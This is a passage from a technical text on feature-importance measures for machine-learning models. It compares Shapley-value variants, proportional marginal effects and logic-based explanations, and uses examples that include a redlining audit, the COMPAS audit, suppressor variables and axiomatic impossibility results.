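Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2022) extended Feldman's approach beyond linear regression in *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis*. Researchers in their field call the credit an unused input gets through correlation "Shapley's joke". It matters to engineers who want to find inputs they can fix at a constant value, since an input the simulation never uses may get a large score.

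Their method starts from what the model loses when features are removed. Let t(u) be the share of the prediction's variance that remains unexplained when all the features outside u are known. For a single feature, t is the total Sobol' index. This change alone has no effect on the Shapley value, which comes out the same whether one counts gains from adding features or losses from removing them. The rule for dividing credit has to change too. For two features, the proportional rule is

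score of feature 1 = t({1}) / (t({1}) + t({2}))

With more features, the rule builds up a quantity R, starting from R(∅) = 1:

R(u) = t(u) / Σ_j ( 1 / R(u without j) ), summed over the features j in u

score of j = R(all features) / R(all features without j)

If some features can be dropped together without any loss, they get a score of zero, and the calculation treats them as already removed. For f(x) = x_1, t({1}) is 1 − r² and t({2}) is 0, so x_1 scores 1 and x_2 scores 0 unless the two are perfectly correlated.

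Cho and Joseph (2026), in *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects*, illustrate the difference with a variable that the model barely uses. The formula is

y = x_1 + x_2 + 0.001x_3

All three inputs are Gaussian with variance 1. The correlation between x_1 and x_3 is 0.9, and x_2 is independent of both. The paper reports the scores for x_3, and its general formulas give the scores for x_1 and x_2.

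| Rule | x_1 | x_2 | x_3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley effects | 0.2977 | 0.4996 | 0.2028 |
| Proportional marginal effects | 0.5004 | 0.4996 | 0.0000005 |

Together, x_1 and x_3 account for half the variance. Removing x_1 leaves a million times as much variance unexplained as removing x_3, because x_1's coefficient is a thousand times larger and variance depends on the coefficient's square. The proportional rule divides the half in that ratio, so x_3 gets about a millionth of it. The Shapley rule gives x_3 about two-fifths, because x_3 predicts x_1 well and so gets credit for most of what they jointly explain in the orders where it comes first.

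The proportional rule violates the additivity axiom, so a feature's score for a sum of two quantities is no longer the sum of its scores for each. Its scores also change abruptly when the correlation between two features becomes perfect. For f(x) = x_1, the rule gives x_1 all the credit at a correlation of 0.999 but splits the credit equally at exactly 1, where nothing in the data distinguishes the two features. With real data, an analyst may be unable to tell which of two near-copies deserves the credit, yet the rule gives almost all of it to whichever one appears more important in the estimate.

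Cho and Joseph's measure, PRIME, applies the rule to noisy data without a given model f. A search first adds variables that noticeably reduce the unexplained variance, then drops those whose removal makes no noticeable difference. The proportional rule then divides the credit among the remaining variables, and all others get zero. Keeping fewer variables also saves computation, because each one doubles the number of sets to evaluate. But when two columns are exact copies, the search may keep only one, which then gets all the credit.

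In one test, five inputs determined the outcome, and each had a proxy made to correlate strongly with it. With only 100 observations, PRIME gave the proxies zero credit most of the time, using a median of 32 sets instead of 1,024. Shapley scores for boosted trees fitted to the same data gave the proxies some credit. Cho and Joseph measured PRIME's error against the exact proportional scores, so the test shows that PRIME estimates importance well under its own definition. Someone who wants proxies to get credit would consider this result a failure.

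On a data set of 1,030 concrete strength measurements, PRIME ranked the water-to-binder ratio and the concrete's age highest. Both methods had the same top three variables, but the Shapley scores also gave some importance to all the others, which Cho and Joseph consider possibly unrealistic. The methods differ mostly on the minor variables, for which no one knows the right answer.

### Redlining

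The strongest reason to credit unused variables is that doing so can reveal discrimination. A lender barred from using race can still refuse loans in mostly Black districts, a practice called redlining. The lender's formula doesn't use race, so every interventional score for race is zero. Mase and colleagues consider a method inadequate for studying fairness if it counts a model as fair merely because the model's inputs omit the protected attribute.

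An invented example shows what a conditional score adds. Half of a bank's applicants are Black and half are White. Of the Black applicants, 90% live in the north of the city, compared with 10% of the White applicants. The model approves everyone from the south and refuses everyone from the north, so it approves 50% of all applicants but only 10% of Black applicants. The scores below, in percentage points, are for a Black applicant from the north.

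| Value function | District | Race |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | −50 | 0 |
| Conditional | −30 | −20 |

When race comes first, it lowers the expected approval rate from 50% to 10%, a change of −40 percentage points. When it comes second, the district already determines the decision, so race adds nothing. Race's score is the average of the two, −20 points. An auditor can see from this score that the model's decisions vary with race, which the interventional score cannot show.

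The score is less convincing as an explanation for one person. A Black applicant from the south gets the loan, but the conditional score for race is again −20, with +70 for the district. Race did not count against this applicant. The −20 describes how race is associated with decisions across the bank's applicants in general.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) call this disagreement the indirect influence debate in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. They contrast Adler and colleagues, who hold that a feature's information can reach the model through other features that predict it, with Merrick and Taly, who find it paradoxical to credit a feature when changing it has no effect. Kumar and colleagues think both kinds of value function have serious problems.

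One of these problems affects the audit itself, because the conditional score for race depends on which other columns the auditor lists. Suppose the bank's records also contain a column that matches race exactly. Race and its copy then get −13.3 each, and the district gets −23.3, although the model and its decisions are unchanged. With k identical columns, counting race itself, each gets −40/(k + 1). With ten, race gets only −3.6, while the ten columns together get −36.4. A bank could make race look unimportant by adding redundant columns, unless the auditor treats them as a single feature.

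Kumar and colleagues discuss a 2019 proposal by Frye and others to avoid this by using only orders in which causes come before their effects. If the analyst treats race as a cause of where people live, race always comes first and gets −40, the district gets −10, and copies that follow from race get nothing. But the scores then depend on the analyst's causal assumptions, which people may dispute as much as the audit's conclusion.

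### The COMPAS audit

Mase and colleagues applied cohort Shapley to COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending that Fisher and colleagues studied with substitute models. They used the 5,278 Black and White defendants among the 6,172 in the journalists' data from Broward County. COMPAS did not take race as an input, but the audit included it as a feature, along with gender, age group, number of prior arrests and whether the charge was a felony. The prediction was 1 if COMPAS placed the defendant in the top six of its ten risk groups and 0 otherwise. The outcome was 1 if the police arrested the defendant again within two years.

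Cohort Shapley can score the predictions of COMPAS, the secret tool, and also the residual, which is the outcome minus the prediction. The residual is negative when COMPAS predicts a rearrest that doesn't happen. Mase and colleagues report the averages below for the prediction and the residual. The averages for the outcome are the sums of those two, because Cohort Shapley scores are additive.

| Average score of race for | Black defendants | White defendants |
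|---|---|---|
| The prediction | +0.067 | −0.101 |
| The outcome | +0.031 | −0.047 |
| The residual | −0.036 | +0.054 |

Race made a difference of 0.168 between the groups in the prediction but only 0.078 in the outcome. On average, the tool overstated the risk of Black defendants and understated that of White defendants. To test whether sampling error could explain this, Mase and colleagues reweighted the defendants at random 1,000 times, and the effects on the residual remained clearly different from zero. Gender had a larger effect for women, whose average score on the residual was −0.082.

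The averages in the last row are almost the same as the plain group averages of the residual (−0.035 and +0.054), which can be computed without Shapley values. Cohort Shapley adds a score for each defendant. Race's score for the prediction was positive for every Black defendant and negative for every White defendant, but its scores for false positives and false negatives included a few exceptions. Such exceptions could lead an investigator to individual cases that group averages hide.

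The data are a weak basis for judging COMPAS. Mase and colleagues say they are probably inadequate for that purpose and use them because they are a familiar benchmark. They acknowledge that the defendants were awaiting trial, and critics of the original investigation point out that using the tool in probation and parole is a different matter. Critics also question the two-year period. The tool's developers trained it on more features than the public data contain, so a missing feature could account for part of what the audit assigns to race. An arrest is also an imperfect sign of a new crime.

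Rudin, Wang and Coker found no evidence that COMPAS depends on race except through age and criminal history, and found that a model based on age alone would produce the same kind of racial gap in false positives and false negatives. Race would have a nonzero conditional score in such a model whenever the groups' age distributions differ. That score is a useful warning if the question is who bears the errors, but it would be wrong to infer from it that the designers had covertly built race into the formula, because the score can be nonzero either when a district is chosen as a stand-in for race or when an age effect happens to fall unequally on the groups.

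### Advice and causation

Credit for an unused variable is useless or even harmful to a person who wants a different decision. Mase and colleagues give the example of telling loan applicants to change a feature that the model ignores. If f(x) = x_1, changing x_2 from 1.5 to −1.5 reverses the sign of x_2's conditional score but doesn't change the prediction.

This supports the argument of Janzing and colleagues for setting a feature instead of conditioning on it. Their 2020 paper, which Taufiq and colleagues summarize, makes the argument precise by distinguishing an applicant's real characteristics from the numbers in the model's input boxes. Real age may affect real income, but the number in the age box depends only on real age, and changing it does not change the number in the income box. When the age box is set, the other boxes should therefore keep their ordinary distribution in the data,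 which gives the interventional value function.

By this argument, the interventional score measures the causal effect of the model's inputs on its output. Heskes and colleagues instead want the causal effect of the real characteristics, so they let an intervention on one characteristic affect others. For f(x) = x_1 with correlation r, the scores then depend on why the features are correlated. If x_2 causes x_1, setting x_2 changes the expected prediction to r x_2, and x_2 gets a score of r x_2/2, as in the conditional version. If x_1 causes x_2, or something else causes both, setting x_2 doesn't change the expected prediction, and its score is zero.

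As with rainfall and soil colour, the conditional score gives both variables the same credit and the interventional score gives neither any. Only the score that uses the causal structure distinguishes them, but someone must supply that structure. An auditor who suspects redlining may not need that score, since a strong association between race and refusals already justifies an investigation.

A separate objection is that correlation dilutes the scores. Suppose all p variables are perfectly correlated, but the formula uses only x_1 and x_2. Cho and Joseph note that each variable gets a Shapley effect of 1/p. With 100 variables, each gets 0.01, and an analyst who drops every variable below 0.05 would discard them all. Removing variables one at a time also fails, because every total Sobol' index is zero. The problem is partly that the analyst wants individual scores when the data support only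 a conclusion about the group. But where a formula is available, the interventional score avoids the dilution because it is calculated from the formula's coefficients.

### True to the model or true to the data

*True to the Model or True to the Data?*, a 2020 paper by Chen, Janizek and colleagues, proposes that the choice between interventional and conditional scores should depend on the application. Interventional scores are true to the model because they credit only the features it uses, while conditional scores are true to the data because they reflect how the features vary together. The paper favours interventional scores for credit decisions, where applicants want to know what would change their predicted risk, and conditional scores for biological discovery, where scientists use a model to learn about relationships in the data.

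This resolves the applicant's case but fits the auditor's less well, because whether a model redlines is a question about its decisions that nobody can answer without data on who lives where. The slogan combines the choice of what to explain (the prediction, the outcome or the residual) with the separate choice of how to treat features that are not known. In the COMPAS audit, Mase and colleagues used conditional averages for all three quantities, and the scores for the prediction and the outcome differed by a factor of about two. A conditional score for the prediction describes how this particular tool behaves among these particular defendants, so "true to the data" is only a partial description of it.

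Sharing credit between correlated genes can mislead the biologist, but it can also help when the model relies on the wrong gene. Suppose gene A affects the response to a drug, gene B does not, and their correlation is 0.9. If the fitted model uses only A, the Shapley effects are 0.595 for A and 0.405 for B, and the biologist may waste an experiment on B. If the model instead uses only B, which predicts almost as well, the Shapley effect of A is 0.405, but its interventional score is zero, and a biologist relying on that score might never test A.

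Cho and Joseph are also interested in the data rather than a fitted model, but they still treat credit for B as an error. Their position makes sense with a large sample, where the data can show that B adds nothing once A is known. With few observations and near-identical genes, crediting a proxy as insurance is more useful. So even when the goal is to be true to the data, whether a proxy deserves credit depends on how well the data can separate it from the variable it stands for, and on the consequences of following a false lead.

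### Suppressor variables

The opposite puzzle is a variable that the model needs although it is unrelated to the outcome. Statisticians call it a suppressor variable. Let z and d be independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let

y = z, x_1 = z + d, x_2 = d, f(x) = x_1 − x_2

The model recovers y exactly by subtracting the disturbance d. In the earlier example with two microphones, x_2 is the microphone that records only the hum. x_2 by itself is useless for predicting y, but without it the best prediction is x_1/2, which leaves half the variance of y unexplained.

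The table compares x_2 in this model with the unused x_2 in f(x) = x_1. The closed Sobol' index is the share of variance that a feature explains by itself.

| Score of x_2 | Unused, f(x) = x_1 | Suppressor, f(x) = x_1 − x_2 |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0 | −x_2 |
| Conditional | r x_2/2 | x_1/4 − x_2/2 |
| Shapley effect | r²/2 | 1/4 |
| Proportional marginal effect | 0 | 1/3 |
| Total Sobol' index | 0 | 1/2 |
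| Closed Sobol' index | r² | 0 |

Only the closed index assigns the suppressor zero, and it assigns the unused variable more credit than any other global score does. Neither the interventional nor the conditional Shapley value is suitable for someone who wants a suppressor to score zero.

Stefan Haufe, Rick Wilming and colleagues require an important feature to have a statistical association with the outcome. They worry that people read an importance map as a map of where the evidence lies. An object-detection model may use the background of a photograph to correct for lighting, and someone who sees the background highlighted may conclude that the object is there. A doctor could take a highlighted patch of healthy tissue for a sign of disease.

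*The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, which Haufe and Wilming co-wrote, uses a small model to show that the problem does not come from bad training. The outcome y is +1 or −1, and x_1 is y plus noise. The feature x_2 is only noise, but its correlation with the noise in x_1 is c. If the two noises have standard deviations s_1 and s_2, the best possible linear classifier gives the features weights in the ratio

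w_2 / w_1 = −c × s_1/s_2

The weight on x_2 is nonzero whenever the noises are correlated. The model f(x) = x_1 − x_2 is the limiting case with c = 1 and equal standard deviations. A large weight therefore does not show that a variable is associated with the outcome, even in a perfect linear model.

Clark and colleagues then tested whether removing the correlations helps. Whitening transforms the features so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The researchers tried five whitening or related transformations with 16 importance methods on the tetromino images. Correlated backgrounds, which create suppressor pixels, made the methods less precise at picking out the shapes. The three best transformations nearly restored the precision found with uncorrelated backgrounds, although the benefit varied among methods and models. But each transformed feature is a mixture of the original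 pixels, and the researchers trained new models on these mixtures, so the approach does not help an auditor examining an existing model.

The association criterion also needs to be stated more exactly. Suppose y depends on whether two fair coins match. Each coin alone is unrelated to y, but the two together determine it. If we test each feature alone, neither coin counts as important. If we instead test whether a feature is associated with y once the others are known, both coins count, but so does the suppressor d, because it helps to predict y once x_1 is known.

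The tetromino benchmark includes a task of this kind, in which the class depends on whether two shapes have the same sign. If the four combinations of signs are equally common, a pixel that belongs to only one shape is unrelated to the class by itself, yet the benchmark counts it as important. The researchers can distinguish that pixel from a suppressor because they made the images and know that the class depends on the shapes and not on the background. For real data, that distinction requires assumptions about what generated the features.

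Where those assumptions are sound, the criterion suits a reader searching for signs of a disease, but not an engineer who maintains the two-microphone system. If the second microphone fails and its signal drops to zero, the output becomes z + d, and the engineer could not have foreseen this from an importance score of zero.

### The link with impossible inputs

Deciding whether an unused variable can get credit usually also decides whether the model is evaluated on impossible inputs. Changing x_2 while holding the other features fixed gives an unused x_2 no credit, but it produces impossible inputs such as a pregnant man. Conditioning avoids these inputs, but it lets an unused x_2 get credit through x_1. Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22, because conditioning also requires a model of how the features depend on one another.

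Methods that avoid impossible cases do not always credit unused variables. The original version of TreeSHAP uses only observed cases but gives an unused variable no credit, because a tree has no splits on that variable and learning its value cannot change the path a case takes. ManifoldShap is a partial exception. It discards impossible hybrids and otherwise sets features without conditioning, and it usually gives unused variables less credit than conditioning does. But in the example where (1, 1, 0) is impossible, ManifoldShap with a correct classifier gives x_3 the same 8/252.

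With Cohort Shapley, the analyst chooses whether to include race among the features. Leaving it out doesn't remove its influence from the results. In the redlining example, the district would get the full −50.

The total Sobol' index and proportional marginal effects avoid both problems. They average over cases that can occur, and they give an unused variable zero as long as the variables it correlates with are in the list and it isn't an exact copy of one that the model uses. However, both are global scores based on variance, so neither can explain why the bank refused a particular applicant's loan.

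## Whether axioms can single out one definition

Examples rarely settle these disputes, so researchers have tried to list the properties that any sensible importance score should have, and then prove that only one score has them all. Shapley's theorem seems to do this, and papers that explain models with Shapley values often cite it as their justification.

However, the theorem fixes the scores only for a given value function v, and Sundararajan and Najmi point out that the methods use different value functions. In the redlining example, race scores 0 under one v and −20 under the other. Each score follows uniquely from the axioms once its v is chosen, so an auditor can't use the axioms to decide which to report.

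### What each axiom requires of a model

To make the axioms bear on this choice, Sundararajan and Najmi restate them as conditions on the model f. The dummy axiom then becomes sensitivity, which conditional scores violate by giving credit to variables the model doesn't use. An auditor looking for redlining has good reason to reject sensitivity, so adopting it as an axiom assumes an answer to the dispute over whether such variables should get credit.

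Restated, the symmetry axiom requires two features to get equal scores if f treats them alike and they have equal values. Suppose f(x) = x_1 + x_2, each feature is either 1 or 2, and both are 2 in the case being explained. If the features are independent, and 10% of cases have x_1 = 2 while 90% have x_2 = 2, the interventional and conditional scores are both 0.9 for x_1 and 0.1 for x_2. These scores break the restated axiom, but they are reasonable because a rare value moves the prediction further from the average than a common one. The scores are equal if they are computed with a single baseline that has the same value for both features.

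Sundararajan and Najmi also argue that conditional scores violate linearity, their version of additivity. In their example, x_1 is 1 and x_2 is 1 or 2, equally often, except in one very rare case where both are 5. For that case, they give x_2 a score of 22.5 in the model x_2², 0 in the model x_1, and 13.25 in the sum of the two. But they list only x_2 as a feature of the first model and only x_1 as a feature of the second. If both features are listed for every model, x_2 scores 11.25 in the first and 2 in the second, which add up to 13.25. Conditional scores are therefore linear in f as long as the list stays the same. The example shows instead that the scores depend on which features the analyst lists, as they did when the bank's records contained copies of race.

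They give a more awkward example for conditional scores, in which f(x) = 100x_1 + x_2 and the only cases are (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), all equally common. Raising x_2 from 0 to 1 while x_1 stays at 1 raises the prediction from 100 to 101, but the conditional score of x_2 falls from about 16 to −8. The score is higher at x_2 = 0 because that value occurs only with x_1 = 1, so it indicates a high prediction. Anyone who reads the two scores as effects of x_2 would conclude that f decreases as x_2 increases.

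Efficiency, which makes the scores add up to a fixed total, is open to dispute even though it has the same meaning for v and f. Sundararajan and Najmi regard it as part of how the problem is framed, but Kumar and colleagues question that framing with an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton. A beetle grows long wings if the temperature is right and it has at least one of two mutations. If a beetle has both, only the temperature was necessary, so people prefer it as the explanation. A Shapley value that starts from none of the three gives the temperature 2/3 and each mutation 1/6. The temperature ranks first, but both mutations get credit even though the beetle needed only one of them. Whether that is a fault depends on whether the reader wants shares of a total or the conditions that had to hold.

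### Additivity and its substitutes

Kumar and colleagues mainly question the additivity axiom. Adding two games together has little meaning in itself, and they quote a game theory textbook that calls the axiom "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two" (symmetry and dummy). Without additivity, other rules are possible, such as giving dummy features nothing and dividing the total equally among the rest.

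They concede that this alternative works badly for additive models. If f(x) = 100x_1 + x_2 and both features are 1 above their averages, the alternative gives each feature 50.5, while the interventional Shapley values are 100 and 1. But they argue that Shapley values are just as uninformative for products. If f(x) = x_1x_2 and the features are independent with averages of zero, each feature always gets half the prediction. At x_1 = 10 and x_2 = 0.1, the prediction is 1 and each feature gets 1/2. Yet adding 1 to x_1 raises the prediction only to 1.1, while adding 1 to x_2 raises it to 11.

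However, this result follows from symmetry and efficiency, even without additivity. The value function is zero for every set except the full one, so the two features add the same amount to every set and must receive equal shares. The objection therefore applies to the value function, which does not reflect how sensitive the prediction is to each feature.

Shapley values also don't need additivity as an axiom. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) lists a set of axioms that uses monotonicity instead. Monotonicity requires that a feature's score not fall if its increments all stay the same or grow. According to *SHAP-XRT* (2022), the single axiom of balanced contributions can replace dummy, symmetry and additivity. It requires that removing feature k changes feature j's score by as much as removing j changes k's. Someone who finds sums of games meaningless can therefore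 still derive the Shapley value, but only for a given v.

Efficiency, monotonicity and dummy do not single out the Shapley value without symmetry. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) claims that they do, as does the 2017 paper that introduced SHAP, the most popular software for Shapley scores. Sundararajan and Najmi refute the 2017 claim with a method that adds features in a fixed order and credits each with the resulting change in output. This method satisfies all three axioms. For f(x) = x_1x_2x_3, with a baseline of zeros and an input of ones, it gives all the credit to x_3 if x_3 is added last, while the Shapley value gives each feature a third.

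Additivity also has a plain meaning when the quantities themselves add up. A random forest's prediction is the average of its trees' predictions, and in the COMPAS audit the outcome was the prediction plus the residual. An analyst who wants scores for the parts to add up to scores for the whole has a reason to require additivity.

### Extra axioms that conflict

Even with a fixed baseline, Shapley's four restated axioms allow infinitely many methods for continuous features, including baseline Shapley and integrated gradients. Sundararajan and Najmi borrow further axioms from economists who study cost sharing. One of these, scale invariance, requires scores to stay the same when a feature's units change, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Baseline Shapley and integrated gradients both satisfy it, so separating them requires one more axiom.

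- Demand monotonicity: if f never decreases as x_j grows, then raising x_j never lowers its score.
- Proportionality: if f depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, then the scores are proportional to the features' values.

Under some technical conditions, adding demand monotonicity to the other axioms leaves only baseline Shapley, while adding proportionality instead leaves only integrated gradients. Since the two methods differ, no method can satisfy both of these axioms along with the others.

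Each is appealing in some cases. Two electrical resistors in parallel have a combined resistance of x_1x_2/(x_1 + x_2). If both are 1 ohm, integrated gradients from a baseline of zero give x_1 a score of 0.25. Raising x_1 to 3 ohms raises the combined resistance from 0.5 to 0.75, but the score of x_1 falls to 0.19. Under baseline Shapley, the score rises from 0.25 to 0.375, which seems more sensible. But if a bank's model uses only an applicant's total debt, a dollar of card debt should count as much as a dollar of mortgage. Integrated gradients guarantee this, whereas baseline Shapley divided (x_1 + x_2)³ at (5, 1) into 170 and 46 instead of in the ratio 5 to 1.

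These are proper uniqueness results about f, but they don't determine the baseline. Averaging baseline Shapley values over random baselines preserves linearity, dummy and demand monotonicity, so these axioms allow the baseline to be either one typical applicant or a random sample of applicants.

### What the scores cannot reveal about nearby inputs

A score can satisfy the axioms without answering the user's question. Kumar and colleagues give the example f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, so the average prediction is 0. At x = 1, the prediction is 2 and x's score is also 2. A user may take the positive score as a reason to raise x, but any change to x would lower the prediction.

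Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, show how general the problem is. Their theorem covers methods that are complete, meaning that the scores sum to f(x) minus the average prediction over the baseline cases. The methods must also be linear, in the sense that if f is a sum of separate terms, each feature's score depends only on its own term. Integrated gradients and interventional Shapley values have both properties. The theorem makes two further assumptions:

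- The baseline cases include some values of x_j outside the neighbourhood of x that the user asks about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to contain functions that follow any curve of interest near x and consist of straight pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks satisfy this.

Suppose a user applies a rule to the scores to decide whether the prediction rises or falls as x_j increases near x. Let p be the rule's lowest chance of a correct answer among models whose prediction rises, and q its lowest chance among models whose prediction falls. The theorem is that p + q ≤ 1, so no rule can have a higher sum than a coin toss, which ignores the model and gives exactly 1.

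Models with one feature show why. Suppose an applicant earns 50,000 dollars and the baseline income is 20,000. Two models both give 0.2 at the baseline and 0.6 for the applicant, but near 50,000 one model's output rises with income and the other's falls. Completeness gives income a score of 0.4 in both models, so no rule that uses only the score can distinguish them. The general proof keeps the model's behaviour near x fixed and changes it elsewhere, which changes the average output over the baseline cases and can produce any score. The same construction works with many features, because linearity and completeness give a score of zero to features the model ignores.

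"No better than random guessing" therefore describes the worst model in the class. Scores may still be informative for typical models, and for linear ones they reveal the direction exactly. Bilodeau and colleagues also average over the simple models f(x) = ax^n − x at x = 1, where a is drawn from a Gaussian distribution. With suitable baselines, the sign of the score disagrees with the sign of the slope in a quarter to a half of cases.

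The experiments used five tabular and three image data sets, with ten neural networks trained on each. The tests moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. Shapley and integrated gradient scores were close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the input, did much better on some tabular tasks. On images, every method was close to guessing.

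The test of direction put the scores at an unnecessary disadvantage. It predicted that raising a feature would help if its score exceeded a threshold. But in a linear model with the average as the baseline, a feature with a positive coefficient and a below-average value has a negative score, even though raising it would help. This may partly explain why integrated gradients did worse with that baseline than with every feature at its minimum, where the problem cannot arise. The theorem doesn't have this weakness, because it covers every rule, including those that take the baseline into account.

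Giving up completeness avoids the theorem, because the gradient, which does not satisfy completeness, always gives the correct answer for small enough changes. Limiting how steep the models can be does not avoid it. Conditional Shapley values violate the theorem's linearity condition when features are correlated, so the theorem does not cover them in that case. It still applies when the features are independent, because they then equal interventional Shapley values.

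The simplest solution is to run the model at nearby inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs this takes if the output never changes faster than the input. Their formula gives five random runs a 92% chance of detecting whether moving a feature by up to 5% can change the output by 1%. For ten features at once, a chance above 90% takes about 20,000 runs. The theorem shows that a score can satisfy its axioms and correctly describe the difference from a baseline without answering the applicant's question about a small raise.

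### Rankings that must survive retraining

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a different kind of limit. It takes the importance score as given and concerns the ranking of features across many models. They ask for a ranking with three properties:

- Faithful: if feature j scores higher than k in a model, the ranking for that model puts j above k.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model in the class.
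- Complete: the ranking decides every pair, without ties. This is unrelated to the completeness of Shapley scores.

No ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if two models in the class score features j and k in opposite orders. A complete ranking must place one feature above the other, say j above k. A stable ranking must then place j above k for both models, so it is not faithful to the model that scores k higher. A computer has checked the proof.

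The result depends on such a pair of models existing. Caraker and colleagues show that the pair exists if j and k are interchangeable in the data and the class contains, for every model, a copy with the two features swapped. The copy is equally accurate, and if j scores above k in the original, k scores above j in the copy. This argument doesn't require correlation, so two independent features that matter equally can also reverse order. Correlation makes the reversals larger, as with forecasts that can rely on either of two barometers.

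Their claim that no ranking can have all three properties when features are collinear is therefore too broad. If y = 10x_1 + x_2 plus noise and the correlation is 0.5, every accurate model relies more on x_1, and the three properties don't conflict. Their formulas for the size of the problem are also less reliable than the theorem. In an idealized account of boosted trees, two equally useful features with a correlation of 0.9 differ in score by a factor of 5.26, but in simulations the trees split on one feature only 1.3 to 2.5 times as often as on the other, depending on their depth. Still, instability is common, and they found it in 68% of 77 public data sets.

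A user can give up any of the three properties. An auditor of one bank's model doesn't need stability. A biologist can instead give up completeness, and Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the scores of at least 25 models and reporting ties. Neither choice determines which score to average. Caraker and colleagues also mistakenly state that Bilodeau and colleagues proved that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, when the theorem is about methods that have both.

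### Replacing averages with guarantees

Some critics conclude that the value function needs replacing. Joao Marques-Silva and colleagues base importance on logic, and ask which features are sufficient to guarantee a prediction. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their values in the explained case guarantees the model's output, whatever values the other features take. It is minimal if no smaller subset of it is also sufficient. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

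*Explainability is Not a Game*, an article from this programme, describes a college that predicts how many extracurricular activities each student will take up. The model predicts 1 for every honours student. For other students, it predicts 4 for arts students from non-urban households, 7 for arts students from urban households, and 0 for those who study humanities or sciences. The case to explain is an honours student from an urban household who studies sciences. Because the model predicts 1 for all honours students and no one else, honours status is the only relevant feature.

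The Shapley calculation treats all 12 combinations as equally likely. A second version of the model predicts 2 and 3 where the first predicts 4 and 7.

| Score | Honours | Household | Field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, with predictions of 4 and 7 | 0 | 1/12 | −1/2 |
| Shapley, with predictions of 2 and 3 | 5/18 | 1/36 | −2/9 |
| Logic-based, either version | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the original model, honours status is the only relevant feature, but it scores zero and ranks below both irrelevant features. Changing the model's predictions for arts students without honours moves honours status to first place, even though the student whose prediction is being explained has honours and does not study arts.

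The zero comes from cancellation. Learning only that the student is in the honours programme lowers the expected number from the average prediction, 17/12, to 1. If we already know that the student studies sciences, the same fact raises it from 1/2 to 1. The article is right that such a zero would mislead someone who takes it to mean "no influence". But the Shapley scores correctly divide the difference between 1 and 17/12, which is a separate task from finding what guarantees the 1. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) similarly treats Shapley values and minimal sufficient sets as two equally valid views of a correct explanation.

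*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) reviews a repair that keeps Shapley's formula but changes the value function. The new v(u) is 1 if fixing the features in u guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise. This gives the last row of the table. Irrelevant features always score zero, and the method works for outputs that aren't numbers, such as blood types. However, the scores can't be negative, so they don't show whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction.

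For numerical predictions, the repair also requires the analyst to choose how far apart two outputs can be and still count as the same. If the college treats predictions that differ by at most 1 as equivalent, then studying sciences also guarantees the result, because it leaves only 0 and 1 as possible outputs. Honours status and field of study then score 1/2 each.

The analyst must also choose which inputs the guarantee covers. The earlier model f_2(x) = x_1x_2(1 − x_3) predicts 0 for every case that can occur. If the guarantee covers all inputs, the case (0, 0, 0) has scores of 1/2, 1/2 and 0, because the model predicts 1 for the impossible input (1, 1, 0). If it covers only possible inputs, no feature needs to be fixed and all three scores are zero. Létoffé and colleagues allow the analyst to use a sample such as the training data, which also makes the calculation faster. But if only one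 person in the sample is 37, age alone appears to guarantee that person's prediction.

They compared the repaired scores with those from the SHAP software on 11 data sets, measuring the overlap between rankings on a scale from 0 to 1. They report essentially no correlation. But the average overlap, with features ranked by their SHAP scores, was 0.84 on one data set, 0.70 on another, and close to zero on the images of handwritten digits. We would expect low overlap from two different definitions, and it doesn't show which is better.

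Even researchers who accept minimal sufficient sets can combine them differently. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* rejects the Shapley value for this purpose because calculating it requires sets other than the minimal ones.

### Building scores from simple pieces

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, think the usual axioms are too strong. Suppose a method is complete for a baseline b, is linear in the model f, and gives unused variables a score of zero. If f depends only on x_j, then x_j must score f(x) − f(b), and every other feature must score zero. For a smooth f, the scores must equal the gradient times (x − b), plus a remainder. Under a further continuity condition, a bound on the remainder shrinks as f becomes less curved, and for a linear model there is no remainder. The axioms therefore determine the scores where these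 methods already agree, but allow different scores when the model is strongly curved.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau keep only the linearity axiom and start with the simplest models, which output 1 inside a rectangular region and 0 outside it. The analyst decides how to score the features of such a model. Sums of these models can approximate any continuous model, so linearity and a continuity condition extend the scores to all continuous models.

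In their two-feature example, both features run from 0 to 1. Inside the region, each feature's score is the length of the other feature's side. They reason that a condition that is nearly always met explains little. In a general model f, the score of x_1 is then the average of f over all values of x_2, with x_1 held fixed. For f(x) = x_1, this gives x_2 a score of 1/2 at every input, even though the model doesn't use x_2. The score is an average prediction, and it makes sense as a contribution only after subtracting the overall average of 1/2.

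Other starting scores lead to other methods, several of which already exist. A classical theorem supports the approach by showing that every linear and suitably continuous score is a weighted integral of f. But the theorem does not determine the weights, so the analyst must decide how to score a rectangle instead of the whole model.

### An axiom only about zero

In *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) call importance inherently subjective and propose only one axiom, that a feature x_j has zero importance if and only if it gives no information about the outcome y once the other features are known. They exclude features that are exact functions of the others, since otherwise two identical barometers would both have to score zero. The axiom rules out Shapley values that give credit to a mere proxy, and it requires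 credit for a suppressor variable.

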